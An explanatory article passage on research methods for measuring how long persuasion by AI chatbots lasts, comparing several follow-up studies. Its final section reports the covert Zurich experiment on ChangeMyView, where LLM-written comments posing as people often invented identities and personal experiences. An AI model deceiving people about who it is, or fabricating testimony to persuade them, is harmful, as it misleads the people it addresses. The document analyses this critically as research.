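With a standard deviation of 25, a study needs about 69 people per group to detect the immediate effect of 12 points, and 625, about nine times as many, to detect the later effect of 4 points. If only 55 per cent return, the researchers must recruit nearly 2,300 people in total. The multiplier can be larger than nine when the analysis adjusts for first ratings, because they predict later ratings less well as time passes. If the correlation between first and later ratings falls from 0.8 to 0.6 over the month, the adjustment reduces the required sample by 64 per cent for the immediate effect but only 36 per cent for the later one, and the multiplier rises to 16.

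A study can easily be large enough to find a significant effect on the day but too small to find one a month later, and its researchers may wrongly conclude that the effect disappeared. Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue against conspiracy theories about the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, and this lowered belief in them by about 7 points. Around a month later, they asked 872 returning participants about conspiracy theories concerning a newer event, a church attack in Michigan. Those who had argued with the chatbot scored 0.5 points lower, with an interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 higher. This tested whether scepticism had carried over to a new subject, which is harder than remaining sceptical about the old one. Even so, the interval includes both no effect and an effect a third the size of the original.

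Costello and colleagues worried about this, so they had also planned a second analysis, which predicts each person's belief at follow-up from their ratings just before and just after the conversation. If people whose ratings fell more during the conversation believe less later, that suggests the changes persist. This analysis is more sensitive but lacks the protection of random assignment, and they call its results only suggestive.

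Random measurement error can also look like persistence. Suppose nobody's mind ever changes, but every rating contains some random error, so that any two ratings by the same people correlate at 0.8. In a regression that includes the first rating, the second will still help predict the third, because two noisy readings of an attitude are better than one. Its coefficient would be 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44, and a careless reader might think that 44 per cent of some change had persisted.

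Measuring whether effects build up with repeated exposure is even harder. Baum and colleagues estimated that testing whether a second partisan article adds to the effect of the first would take at least 11,000 people, even if the second article worked as well as the first.

### What else moves answers between surveys

People may remember their earlier answers. If everyone repeated the answer they gave a month ago, the treated group would still average 44 and the control group 32, so the retention ratio would be 100 per cent even if nobody could recall a single argument. The control group does not solve this problem, because its members would also repeat their earlier answers and the gap between the groups would stay the same.

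*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), an experiment in three countries, found an effect that seemed to persist after a week among the American participants. Repetition fully explained this apparent persistence when the analysis separated people who were asked a question they had already answered from people who were asked a new one. Researchers can avoid mistaking repeated answers for persistence by adding new questions on the same subject at follow-up, or by skipping the immediate rating for a random part of each group, so that those people have no recent answer to repeat.

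Participants also hear other messages after the conversation. Comparison with a control group removes the effect of news that moves both groups equally. But if landlords run a campaign that rebuts the chatbot's arguments, it can shrink the difference between the groups by undoing the treated group's belief change. The same conversation could then have a retention ratio of one half in a quiet month and one tenth during a campaign, and both figures would be correct. In one of their experiments, Baum and colleagues let some people choose what to read in the second survey, to imitate ordinary life. Only about a third picked the same outlet as before, and what they had read the first time did not significantly affect their choice.

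The timing of the debriefing poses a more awkward problem. If a chatbot used false claims, the researchers ought to correct them soon, but the follow-up will then measure only what survives the correction. Waiting until after the follow-up keeps the correction from affecting the measurement, but leaves people misinformed for a month. Either choice can be acceptable, depending on the study. However, retention ratios from people who were told "the chatbot was trying to persuade you" before the follow-up aren't directly comparable with ratios from people who weren't.

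### A stable average can hide unstable people

A treatment effect can stay at 12 points even if some people lose their new view. If half the group gained 24 points on the day and lost them all within a month, while the other half gained nothing at first and 24 points later, the average would be 12 both times.

The retention ratio of one third is ambiguous in the same way. Everyone may have kept a third of the change, or a third of the people may have kept all of it while the rest returned to their starting point. As with the immediate effect, the second case matters more for a vote. Researchers can track each person's rating across the three surveys, but random error makes people look less stable than they are.

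### When persuasion grows

Effects sometimes grow over time. During the Second World War, American researchers found that an army propaganda film had changed soldiers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. They called this a sleeper effect, and suspected that soldiers had at first discounted the film because they distrusted its makers, but later remembered its message and forgot its source.

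Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested the idea on Yale students. Each read four short articles on current controversies, such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible. The researchers told some students that an article came from a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and told others that the same article came from a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Right afterwards, opinion had moved towards the article in a net 23 per cent of cases for trusted sources and about 7 per cent for distrusted ones. Four weeks later, without warning, the students answered the same questionnaire again. By then their scepticism towards the distrusted sources had faded. The follow-up was well disguised for its time, but it was small, as only 61 of the 223 students attended all three sessions.

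A later rise in agreement is evidence of persuasion only if it exceeds the rise in the control group. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 sets of results in which people had a reason to discount a message. Their agreement rose over time by 0.08 standard deviations on average, but agreement among people who had received no message rose by the same amount. Agreement with messages from credible sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations. On average, then, discounted messages kept their effect while credible ones lost some of theirs, which researchers call a relative sleeper effect. An absolute sleeper effect, a rise beyond the control group's, appeared only when people were able and motivated to think about the message and the reason to distrust it came afterwards. In those cases the rise was about 0.25 standard deviations, or 6 points on a scale with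 a standard deviation of 25.

The order matters because the influence of a message and the influence of a reason to distrust it can fade at different speeds, according to Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues, who ran 17 experiments on the sleeper effect. If people read the arguments first and the warning second, the warning's influence tends to fade sooner. An apparent sleeper effect can also occur when a message backfires at first and people then drift back to their original view. A control group reveals this too, since the treated group would start below it and never rise above it.

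Baum and colleagues note that recent studies have rarely found sleeper effects, so there is little reason to expect one by default. But a debriefing after a persuasive chat creates the right order for a sleeper effect, with the arguments first and the reason to distrust them second. Some of the persuasion that the debriefing removed might therefore return within weeks, and a single survey straight after the debriefing would miss it.

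### What to fix before the first conversation

Researchers who make these choices after seeing the data can find persistence, or its absence, almost at will. Three outcomes, two follow-up dates and two methods of analysis make twelve tests. If the tests were independent and nothing had lasted, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 46 per cent. In two of their experiments, Baum and colleagues compared two news channels on two outcomes each. A week later, two of the eight effects were statistically significant, so a writer could cite those two as evidence of persistence or the other six as evidence against it.

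Researchers planning a follow-up should specify the main outcome, its exact wording, the date of the survey, and which analysis counts if two disagree. They should calculate the sample size from the smallest lasting effect that would matter, allow for people who won't return, and commit to estimating both the immediate and the lasting effect among those who do. They should also list the traits they will use for reweighting and state how large a gap in return rates between the groups would require bounds on the effect. Participants in both groups should get the same invitation and payment, and the researchers should decide when to debrief them and what to say.

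Researchers also need to define "lasting" beforehand, preferably as a minimum effect at a set date, such as at least 3 points after three months. They would then accept the result only if the whole confidence interval fell on one side of that minimum. "Still significantly above zero" is a bad definition because half a point could count as lasting in a large study while 5 points counted as gone in a small one.

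## How much of the change made by language models lasts?

Studies that followed up with people after a conversation with a language model have found results ranging from no detectable fading after two months to a loss of about six sevenths of the effect after ten months. The different delays explain part of that range. Much of the rest probably depends on what the model was arguing about and how many other views people heard afterwards.

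### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of lasting change. The study included 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory in their own words, explained what evidence had convinced them, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that theory and that evidence for three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

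Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent of its starting level, so someone who began at 80 would typically have ended near 64. Most participants still leaned towards their theory after the conversation, and about a quarter dropped below the midpoint. When the researchers asked again ten days and two months later, the average reduction had not shrunk significantly.

Later work supports the immediate effect better than the lasting one. In the study of theories about Charlie Kirk's assassination, belief in these theories fell immediately, but the test a month later was about a different event.

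In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other researchers had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, so a model evidently doesn't need to be right to persuade people. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the new beliefs. False beliefs might fade faster than true ones over several months, so accuracy could affect how long the change lasts.

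### Policy attitudes after one month

Changes in attitudes towards policies have faded much faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue for political positions with about 42,000 adults in the United Kingdom. The models' strategies ranged from storytelling to presenting many facts, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after the first of three experiments, the team recontacted people who had talked to GPT-4o.

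In one set of conversations, on ten policy issues, the treatment effect fell from 8.8 points to 3.2 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 4.2). In another set, on nearly 700 issues, it fell from 9.0 points to 3.8 (2.9 to 4.6). The retention ratios are 36 and 42 per cent. In each set, the researchers calculated the earlier and later effects in the same people.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message had an immediate effect of 6.1 points, and about half of that, 3.0 points, remained a month later. The immediate effect of conversation was almost 3 points larger than the message's, but after a month the two effects were nearly equal. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this directly and estimated that the difference shrank by 2.8 points over the month, with an interval from 0.5 to 5.2.

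The article's main text reports the conversation's immediate advantage over the message and how well the conversation's effect lasted, but the message's one-month effect appears only in the supplementary tables. That figure matters to anyone deciding whether to spend money on a chatbot or a leaflet. If the errors in the estimates of the message's immediate and one-month effects are unrelated, the share of its effect that remained after a month could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 76 per cent. The message's effect may therefore not really have lasted better than the conversation's, but there is no sign that it lasted worse.

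### Presidential candidates after more than a month

The *Nature* election experiments are harder to interpret because the fraction most often quoted from them is not an ordinary retention ratio. In the American experiment, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had a chatbot argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with more than 2,300 people in late summer 2024. The chatbot barely moved people who already supported its candidate. Among people who preferred the other candidate, preferences shifted by roughly two to four points out of 100, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

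The team contacted participants again more than a month later, and about 84 per cent answered. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the research, reported that roughly one third of the initial change remained, and took this as an answer to critics who thought the change was fleeting. This figure comes from a regression that uses each person's change during the conversation to predict how far she is from her starting point at follow-up. The slope was 0.34, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.44, and would be 0.25 if everyone who did not answer had gone back to her original view.

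The simpler method is to compare people assigned to the pro-Harris chatbot with people assigned to the pro-Trump one, as the researchers did on the first day. At follow-up, the difference in candidate preference was 26 per cent of the original and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Lin and colleagues attribute this to low statistical power, since both the effect and the sample had shrunk. They had chosen the regression in advance to address this problem. In their simulations, the regression detected persistence in 85 per cent of the cases they tried, and the simpler method detected it in 41 per cent.

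Those simulations leave out random error in the first two ratings, which can look like persistence. When ratings are fairly stable, error alone can produce a slope of about 0.44, so the observed slope of 0.34 isn't enough to show that the persuasion lasted. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is correlational, but consider it unlikely that an outside influence during the eight-minute conversation moved both later ratings. That argument doesn't address random error, which can produce such a slope without any outside influence.

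One piece of randomised evidence supports persistence. At follow-up, people who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were about 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.5. But the corresponding figure for Trump was 0.04 points, and the team had not planned to analyse either outcome. A quarter or a third of the effect may well have lasted, but the experiment was too small to show it. The team followed up only the United States experiment, not its later ones in Canada and Poland.

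### AI against debaters and canvassers

The longest follow-up in this group comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. The study tested whether language models could be more persuasive than people who are good at persuasion and have strong reasons to try. The researchers first released their results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up carried out in September.

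Their first three experiments covered ten British policy issues. Participants rated a position on three 0–100 scales, exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political topic. The AI persuader was one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to argue from facts.

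The human persuaders came from several groups:

| Persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

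The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their average effect was about one point higher after this coaching, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

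The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Accurate and inaccurate claims predicted persuasion about equally well.

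### Persuading people to give money

A fourth experiment tested whether the advantage extended to actions. Its 2,888 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, or to an AI about an unrelated subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AppcoUK had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, but here its canvassers typed messages instead of talking to people on their doorsteps.

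Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control conversation (95 per cent interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). Claude also raised the share of people who donated by 6 percentage points, and those who donated gave more.

This is good evidence that the effect goes beyond polite answers on a rating scale, although people may give away a small bonus out of embarrassment. Both kinds of persuader asked for the same donation, so embarrassment alone wouldn't explain Claude's lead unless Claude caused more of it. Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on pressing them towards a commitment, but they also rated it higher on every other tactic.

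### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants to take a follow-up survey. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people responded, about 69 per cent of the original participants. The median delay was ten months for the first two experiments and five for the third. Among the conversations covered by the new survey, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) and was no longer detectable. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than that of human persuaders (0.5 to 2.4).

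The AI thus kept about 14 per cent of its effect and the humans about 5 per cent, but these estimates are too uncertain to show that persuasion by AI lasts longer. Counting only the error in the later effects, the AI's retention ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 per cent, and the humans' from below zero to about 26 per cent. If both had kept exactly 14 per cent, the later human effect would be about 1 point and the AI's lead about 0.8, and both figures lie inside the reported intervals. The AI may still be ahead simply because its initial effect was larger.

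In the donation experiment, returning participants received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation and again chose how much to give. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. Claude's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0, so at most about a third of the original lead could plausibly have lasted.

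This is less of a failure for a charity than it sounds, because the charity keeps the money from the first conversation. A change of mind only has to last until the person acts on it. People can donate on the spot, but they usually vote some time after the conversation.

In the policy experiments, people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human returned at rates that did not differ, and the AI's lead remained after both reweighting and bounding for differential attrition. These checks support the comparison between AI and human persuaders more than they support the 1.9-point figure, whose accuracy depends on whether the treated and control groups lost similar people. The researchers hadn't planned the follow-up before the experiments, but they reused their preregistered statistical models, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable analysis.

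Another complication is that some people in the policy experiments discussed the same issue in more than one experiment. Participants had about four conversations each on average, and someone in the control group for an issue in one experiment could have argued about it with an AI in the next. If that happened often, the control group's later ratings would have moved too, and 1.9 points would be an underestimate.

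### Do lasting effects rule out demand effects?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattentive answers or by participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. This is a reasonable argument about the part of the effect that lasted, because a participant who raised her rating out of politeness in November has little reason to do so again in September, when she is no longer talking to the persuader and has probably forgotten which side it took.

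We can't learn much from the later survey about the other 11 points, because sincere persuasion that people later forgot and courtesy that they later dropped would both disappear between the two surveys. If 4 of the 12.9 points had been courtesy, the sincere part would have been 8.9 points, and its retention ratio would be 21 per cent instead of 14. The later survey can't distinguish this case from one in which all 12.9 points were sincere.

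Participants are also unlikely to have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them after ten months, though some may have done so in the follow-ups at ten days or a month.

### The follow-ups side by side

| Study | What the persuader addressed | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) | A conspiracy theory the person believed | 2 months | Belief about 20% lower | No significant fading | Close to all |
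| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | 10 policy issues | 1 month | 8.8 points | 3.2 points | 36% |
| The same, second set of chats | Nearly 700 policy issues | 1 month | 9.0 points | 3.8 points | 42% |
| The same, written message | 10 policy issues | 1 month | 6.1 points | 3.0 points | 50% |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | US presidential candidates | Over 1 month | 2–3 points | Not distinguishable from zero | 26%, or 34% by regression slope |
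| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI | 10 policy issues | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders | 10 policy issues | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable | 5% |
| The same, AI asking for donations | Save the Children | 4.5 months | 21.3 pence | Not detectable | – |
| The same, canvassers asking for donations | Save the Children | 4.5 months | 6.6 pence | Not detectable | – |

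The two British studies of policy attitudes are the most similar, so it is worth asking whether one curve could describe both. Take 39 per cent as the share left after a month, midway between 36 and 42. If the effect decayed exponentially, the share left after *t* months would be:

*R*(*t*) = 0.39^*t*

On this curve, 0.9 per cent of the effect would remain after five months and 0.008 per cent after ten, when an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 14 per cent remained, and even the low end of the plausible range, 3 per cent, is well above the curve's value at five months. Conversely, an exponential curve that leaves 14 per cent after ten months would have left 82 per cent after one, about twice what the earlier study found.

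A curve with a fast drop and a small lasting remainder fits better. Suppose 14 per cent of the effect is permanent and the other 86 per cent fades quickly, with 29 per cent of that part left after each month. Then 39 per cent of the total effect remains after one month and 21 per cent after two, before it levels off at roughly 14 per cent. But two points can't show whether the remainder is permanent or fading slowly. A follow-up at four months would help distinguish the two curves, because the exponential curve predicts that 2 per cent will remain and the curve with a lasting remainder predicts 15 per cent.

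Joining the two studies assumes that they measured the same process, but they differed in several ways. The earlier study used a single model from 2024 with a mixture of persuasion strategies, while the later one used six mostly newer models that all argued from facts, in longer conversations. The debaters chose the later study's issues because they thought they could win on them, and people may hold weak opinions on such issues. Both studies recruited participants from the same British survey platform, Prolific, but different people returned, and the news had changed between the studies. Exponential decay could still be correct within each study if the newer models' effects fade more slowly.

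### Canvassers and television advertisements

Persuasion without AI varies just as widely in how much of its effect lasts. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent 56 canvassers to the homes of voters in Miami. In conversations of about ten minutes, the canvassers encouraged some voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to relate it to the experience of transgender people. They talked to other voters about recycling. Among the 501 people who came to the door and took part, the first kind of conversation reduced prejudice against transgender people by more than the average decline in American hostility towards gay people between 1998 and 2012, and the effect was still there three months later.

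Kalla and Broockman's larger experiments, in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2020), again found effects that lasted at least four months, but these were much smaller, about 0.08 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is 2 points, close to the 1.9 points that remained of the AI's effect after five to ten months. The similarity may be a coincidence, since one figure concerns attitudes towards excluded groups and the other concerns policies, but it suggests that 1.9 points is respectable for a single conversation months earlier.

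Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw found the opposite pattern in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). During Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign, they randomly varied when and how heavily his advertisements ran in different parts of the state. The heaviest advertising raised his support by about 5 points in the week it aired, but the effect had almost disappeared a week later. A campaign that measured only the first week would have overestimated the value of the advertising.

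Language models seem to fall between the two. Their effects on policy attitudes fade much faster than those of the Miami conversations, but some of the change outlasts anything Gerber and colleagues could detect. The results for professional canvassers in the British study are not evidence against Broockman and Kalla's findings, because those canvassers were typing to strangers about policies they hadn't chosen. A designer also can't simply tell a chatbot to act like a Miami canvasser. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models instructions based on this style of canvassing, and those models were less persuasive at first than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The slower style might still have the larger effect after several months. The one-month data could give an early indication, because the researchers had assigned the strategies at random.

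### Why some changes may last longer

One explanation is that factual beliefs last better than policy attitudes. A person who learns that a photograph used to support a conspiracy theory shows something innocent can't easily go back to finding it suspicious. But her view of rent control depends on how she weighs several things she already knows. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people answer survey questions by drawing on whatever considerations come to mind. Just after discussing rent control with a chatbot, she will mostly recall what it told her about elderly tenants. A month later she may think first of her own rent or of a half-built block of flats, and her rating of the policy will drift back even if she still accepts every fact the chatbot gave her.

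Zaller's account fits an effect that drops quickly but leaves a small lasting change, since the chatbot's arguments would still come to mind occasionally. But a correction doesn't necessarily last just because it concerns a matter of fact rather than preference. John Carey and colleagues, in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* (2022), found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs about the pandemic in the United States, Britain and Canada, but the improvement did not last, even when people saw the checks repeatedly.

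The conspiracy conversations also addressed each person's own reasons. A general fact-check may not cover the evidence that convinced a particular reader, so she can go back to it later. In the 2025 study of policy attitudes, giving models information about the participant added only about 0.4 points to the immediate effect. Tailoring therefore seems to matter little for policy attitudes at first, though it could still be important if it made the change last.

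What people hear afterwards probably also affects how long a change lasts. A Trump supporter who warmed slightly to Harris in late summer 2024 then spent the final weeks of the campaign hearing friends and advertisements argue for Trump. Many conspiracy theories, by contrast, are old, and few people campaign for them as intensely. This would help explain why the effects of election advertisements fade within days, while those of conversations about a topic outside the news can last for months. It also means the same chatbot could have a longer-lasting effect on opinions about an obscure ballot measure than about a presidential race.

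Psychologists have long expected persuasion to last longer when people think hard about the arguments. The AI's long, rapid messages may have left little time for that, so Hackenburg and colleagues thought its effects might have faded faster than those of human persuaders. They found no such difference, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. In the one-month study, the effect of talking with a chatbot shrank at least as fast as the effect of reading a 200-word message, even though conversation should demand more thought. Either the conversations did not make people think harder, or the extra thought did not make the effect last longer.

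Researchers have tested few of these explanations directly. Hölbling and colleagues found that studies of persuasion by language models almost always report outcomes without measuring the psychological processes behind them, even though processes that produce the same immediate change can differ in how long that change lasts. A researcher could separate two of the explanations by randomly assigning people to discuss either a factual claim about rent control, such as its effect on building permits, or the policy itself, then asking everyone about both several months later. If the change in belief about the factual claim lasted while the change in support for the policy faded, differences between conspiracy believers and ordinary voters couldn't explain the result.

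All of these experiments also measured what remained after one or a few conversations, while many people use chatbots every week. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might tire of the same arguments. *Talk2AI* (2026), a collection of more than 30,000 conversational turns, follows participants who discussed one subject, such as climate change or health misinformation, over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four models, so the data are well suited to comparing the models. They would also need to randomise how many conversations each person has to find out whether the fourth adds anything to the first.

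## What can an experiment on a real online community measure?

Participants in most of these chatbot experiments knew researchers were studying them, and many were paid. A field experiment, a randomised experiment in a setting people use for their own purposes, can avoid both problems. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran one on ChangeMyView without telling its users or moderators. They had language models write comments, posted them from accounts that seemed to belong to people, and counted the deltas.

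The researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, explained their reasons in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, arguing that earlier studies took place in artificial settings and often relied on crowdworkers, who are paid and know they are being observed. This is a reasonable criticism. Someone who posts on ChangeMyView has picked the topic herself and wants to discuss it. Demand effects are not a concern because she doesn't know about the researchers and can't adjust her answers to please them, although she may still give a delta to be polite to the commenter.

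### Three kinds of AI comment

A language model first excluded new posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. A computer then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing the conditions by topic and readability. Models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model picked one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content before it was posted.

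| Condition | What the reply was based on | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post's title and text | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by a model from her Reddit history | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, answered by a model trained further on comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
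| Human baseline | Ordinary users' direct replies to posts | 3% | 2–3% |

The random assignment supports comparisons among the first three rows. If the conditions were equal in size, each had about 159 posts in the analysis, and the personalised comments did about 1 percentage point better than the generic ones, with a margin of error of about 8. A gap that small could easily be chance, although The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* credited the personalised comments with the highest persuasive power. The community-aligned comments did about 8 points worse than the generic ones, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 15, so training a model to imitate comments that had won deltas does not seem to have helped it win them.

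### The comparison with human commenters

The AI comments won deltas at three to six times the human rate, the result that drew most attention. This comparison is observational, like the earlier research on deltas, because the researchers did not randomise which posts received human replies. The human rate comes from people who chose whether to comment and on which posts.

The two sets of comments differed in ways that probably affected their success. The AI accounts waited a random time before replying, usually not much longer than 15 minutes, and each of their comments had been chosen over 15 alternatives. The human baseline included hasty comments and comments posted long after the poster had lost interest. Tan and colleagues had found that early replies were more likely to win deltas.

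The baseline also depends on which comments are counted. The earlier study of nine years of discussions found a rate of about 7 per cent among comments that posters are known to have read. Posters are more likely to read a comment that arrives while they are still online. Against a 7 per cent baseline, the generic comments' rate of 17 per cent would be about two and a half times as high, instead of six times. Those discussions came from different years and included replies deep inside threads, so the comparison shows only roughly how much the choice of baseline matters.

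The researchers anticipated some of these objections. The AI's lead remained when they accounted for the time between a post and each comment, and it held across topics and levels of readability. They also counted a person's reply as a success if it started an exchange that led to a delta at any point, which favored the human commenters.

They also compared the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the previous year, which removes many casual commenters. The personalised comments had a higher success rate than 99 per cent of these users, and a higher rate than 98 per cent of experts, who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year. Speed alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the experts still chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. A fair comparison would give human and AI persuaders the same randomly chosen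 posts.

The experiment excluded posts that needed recent knowledge, so it also can't show how well the models would have argued about that month's news, which is often what a propagandist cares about. The exclusion was sensible, because the models would have made mistakes about recent events.

### More than half of the posts are missing

The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because the other 583 had since been deleted. This is a post-treatment exclusion, meaning that cases were removed because of something that happened after the persuader had acted. It carries the same risk as differential attrition, because the comments may have influenced which posts were deleted.

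Suppose two AI persuaders each answer 350 posts, and each earns a delta on 30 posts that stay up. The first irritates people, and 200 of the posts it answered disappear, compared with 150 for the second. Once those posts are excluded, the first has 30 deltas from 150 posts, or 20 per cent, and the second has 30 from 200, or 15 per cent. The first therefore looks more persuasive, although both earned the same number of deltas from the same number of posts.

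To see how much the exclusion could matter in Zurich, assume again that the three conditions were equal in size. Their average success rate was then 14.6 per cent, which is about 70 deltas from 478 posts. The rate for all 1,061 posts depends on what would have been found in the missing ones:

| Assumption about the 583 dropped posts | Deltas | Rate among 1,061 posts |
|---|---|---|
| None gave the AI a delta | 70 | 7% |
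| They gave deltas at the human baseline rate | 86 | 8% |
| They gave deltas as often as the others | 155 | 15% |
| All of them gave a delta | 653 | 62% |

The last row is absurd, but the first is not. Moderators can remove a post if the poster doesn't reply in time, and a poster who doesn't reply gives no deltas. Many of the missing posts therefore probably belong near the top of the table.

Comparing 7 per cent for the AI with 3 per cent for people may understate the AI's lead, because the human baseline may also leave out deleted posts. If it does, the baseline is too high for the same reason, and correcting both figures might barely change the ratio between them. If the baseline includes deleted posts, the AI had an advantage that the human commenters did not. Either way, 17 or 18 per cent is a success rate among posts that survived, and it probably overstates how often a comment on a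 new post would win a delta.

After the experiment became public, The Decoder reported larger totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of just under 8 per cent. These totals don't contradict the abstract, because the researchers wrote it while the experiment was still running, counted posts rather than comments, and left out deleted posts. If about 70 of the 137 deltas came from the 478 analysed posts, the other 67 or so came from deleted posts, later posts or additional comments. Some of the deleted posts may therefore have produced deltas, which would make the first row of the table too pessimistic.

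The overall rate of 8 per cent is also hard to interpret, because posters may never have had a chance to see some of the comments. The researchers told the forum that they had started with 34 accounts and that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). A shadow-banned account can keep posting, but other users can't see its posts. If the 1,783 comments include hidden ones, 8 per cent understates the success rate of the visible ones.

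### Invented lives as part of the treatment

Many of the comments that posters saw included personal claims as well as arguments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release, and used a language model to label each one. The supposed author claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a history of trauma, in 42.9 per cent of them, and relied on claims of personal experience in 64.7 per cent. Because a language model had written the comments, any claims about the author's own life were invented.

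Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors, but some of their categories are broad. They report that 46.1 per cent of comments referred to the other person's identity. That probably overstates how often the AI addressed a poster's own background, since one of their examples is a comment that only mentions teenagers. The figure for invented identities is more informative because it covers first-person claims.

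If each condition supplied about a third of the comments, the 42.9 per cent with invented identities must have come from more than one condition, although The Decoder suggested that these identities belonged to the personalised condition. The archive doesn't show which condition each comment came from, so nobody outside the team can work out how many comments with invented identities each condition produced.

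The treatment therefore included the argument, the invented life behind it and the poster's belief that a person had written it. If a poster thinks that a policy harms nobody and a commenter replies that it harmed her, the poster may give a delta because the reply is a counterexample. That would be sensible if the testimony were true, but here it was fabricated. We can learn something from the experiment about how persuasive a model is when it is free to lie about who it is, but not about how persuasive its arguments are.

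Comparing deltas for comments with and without an invented identity wouldn't solve this, because the models may have invented identities more often on personal topics, where posters might be easier or harder to persuade. Researchers would need to randomise the use of invented identities. They could have the same model answer a randomly chosen half of the posts with instructions to use only public evidence, and the rest without that restriction, though few forums would agree to the unrestricted replies.

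The invented lives also affect the comparison with people. The AI could invent a suitable experience for any post, while an honest commenter can only describe experiences she has had. Jaidka and Ahmed found that the AI comments claimed authority far more often than human comments did in earlier studies of the forum. They did not compare AI and human comments within the same threads, and they name that comparison as a priority for future work.

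### Threads are shared

Everyone who replies to a post on ChangeMyView is competing for the same person's attention. This creates interference, in which one participant's treatment affects another's outcome. The rent control experiment avoids this because participants use separate chat windows and never meet, so what the chatbot tells one can't affect another.

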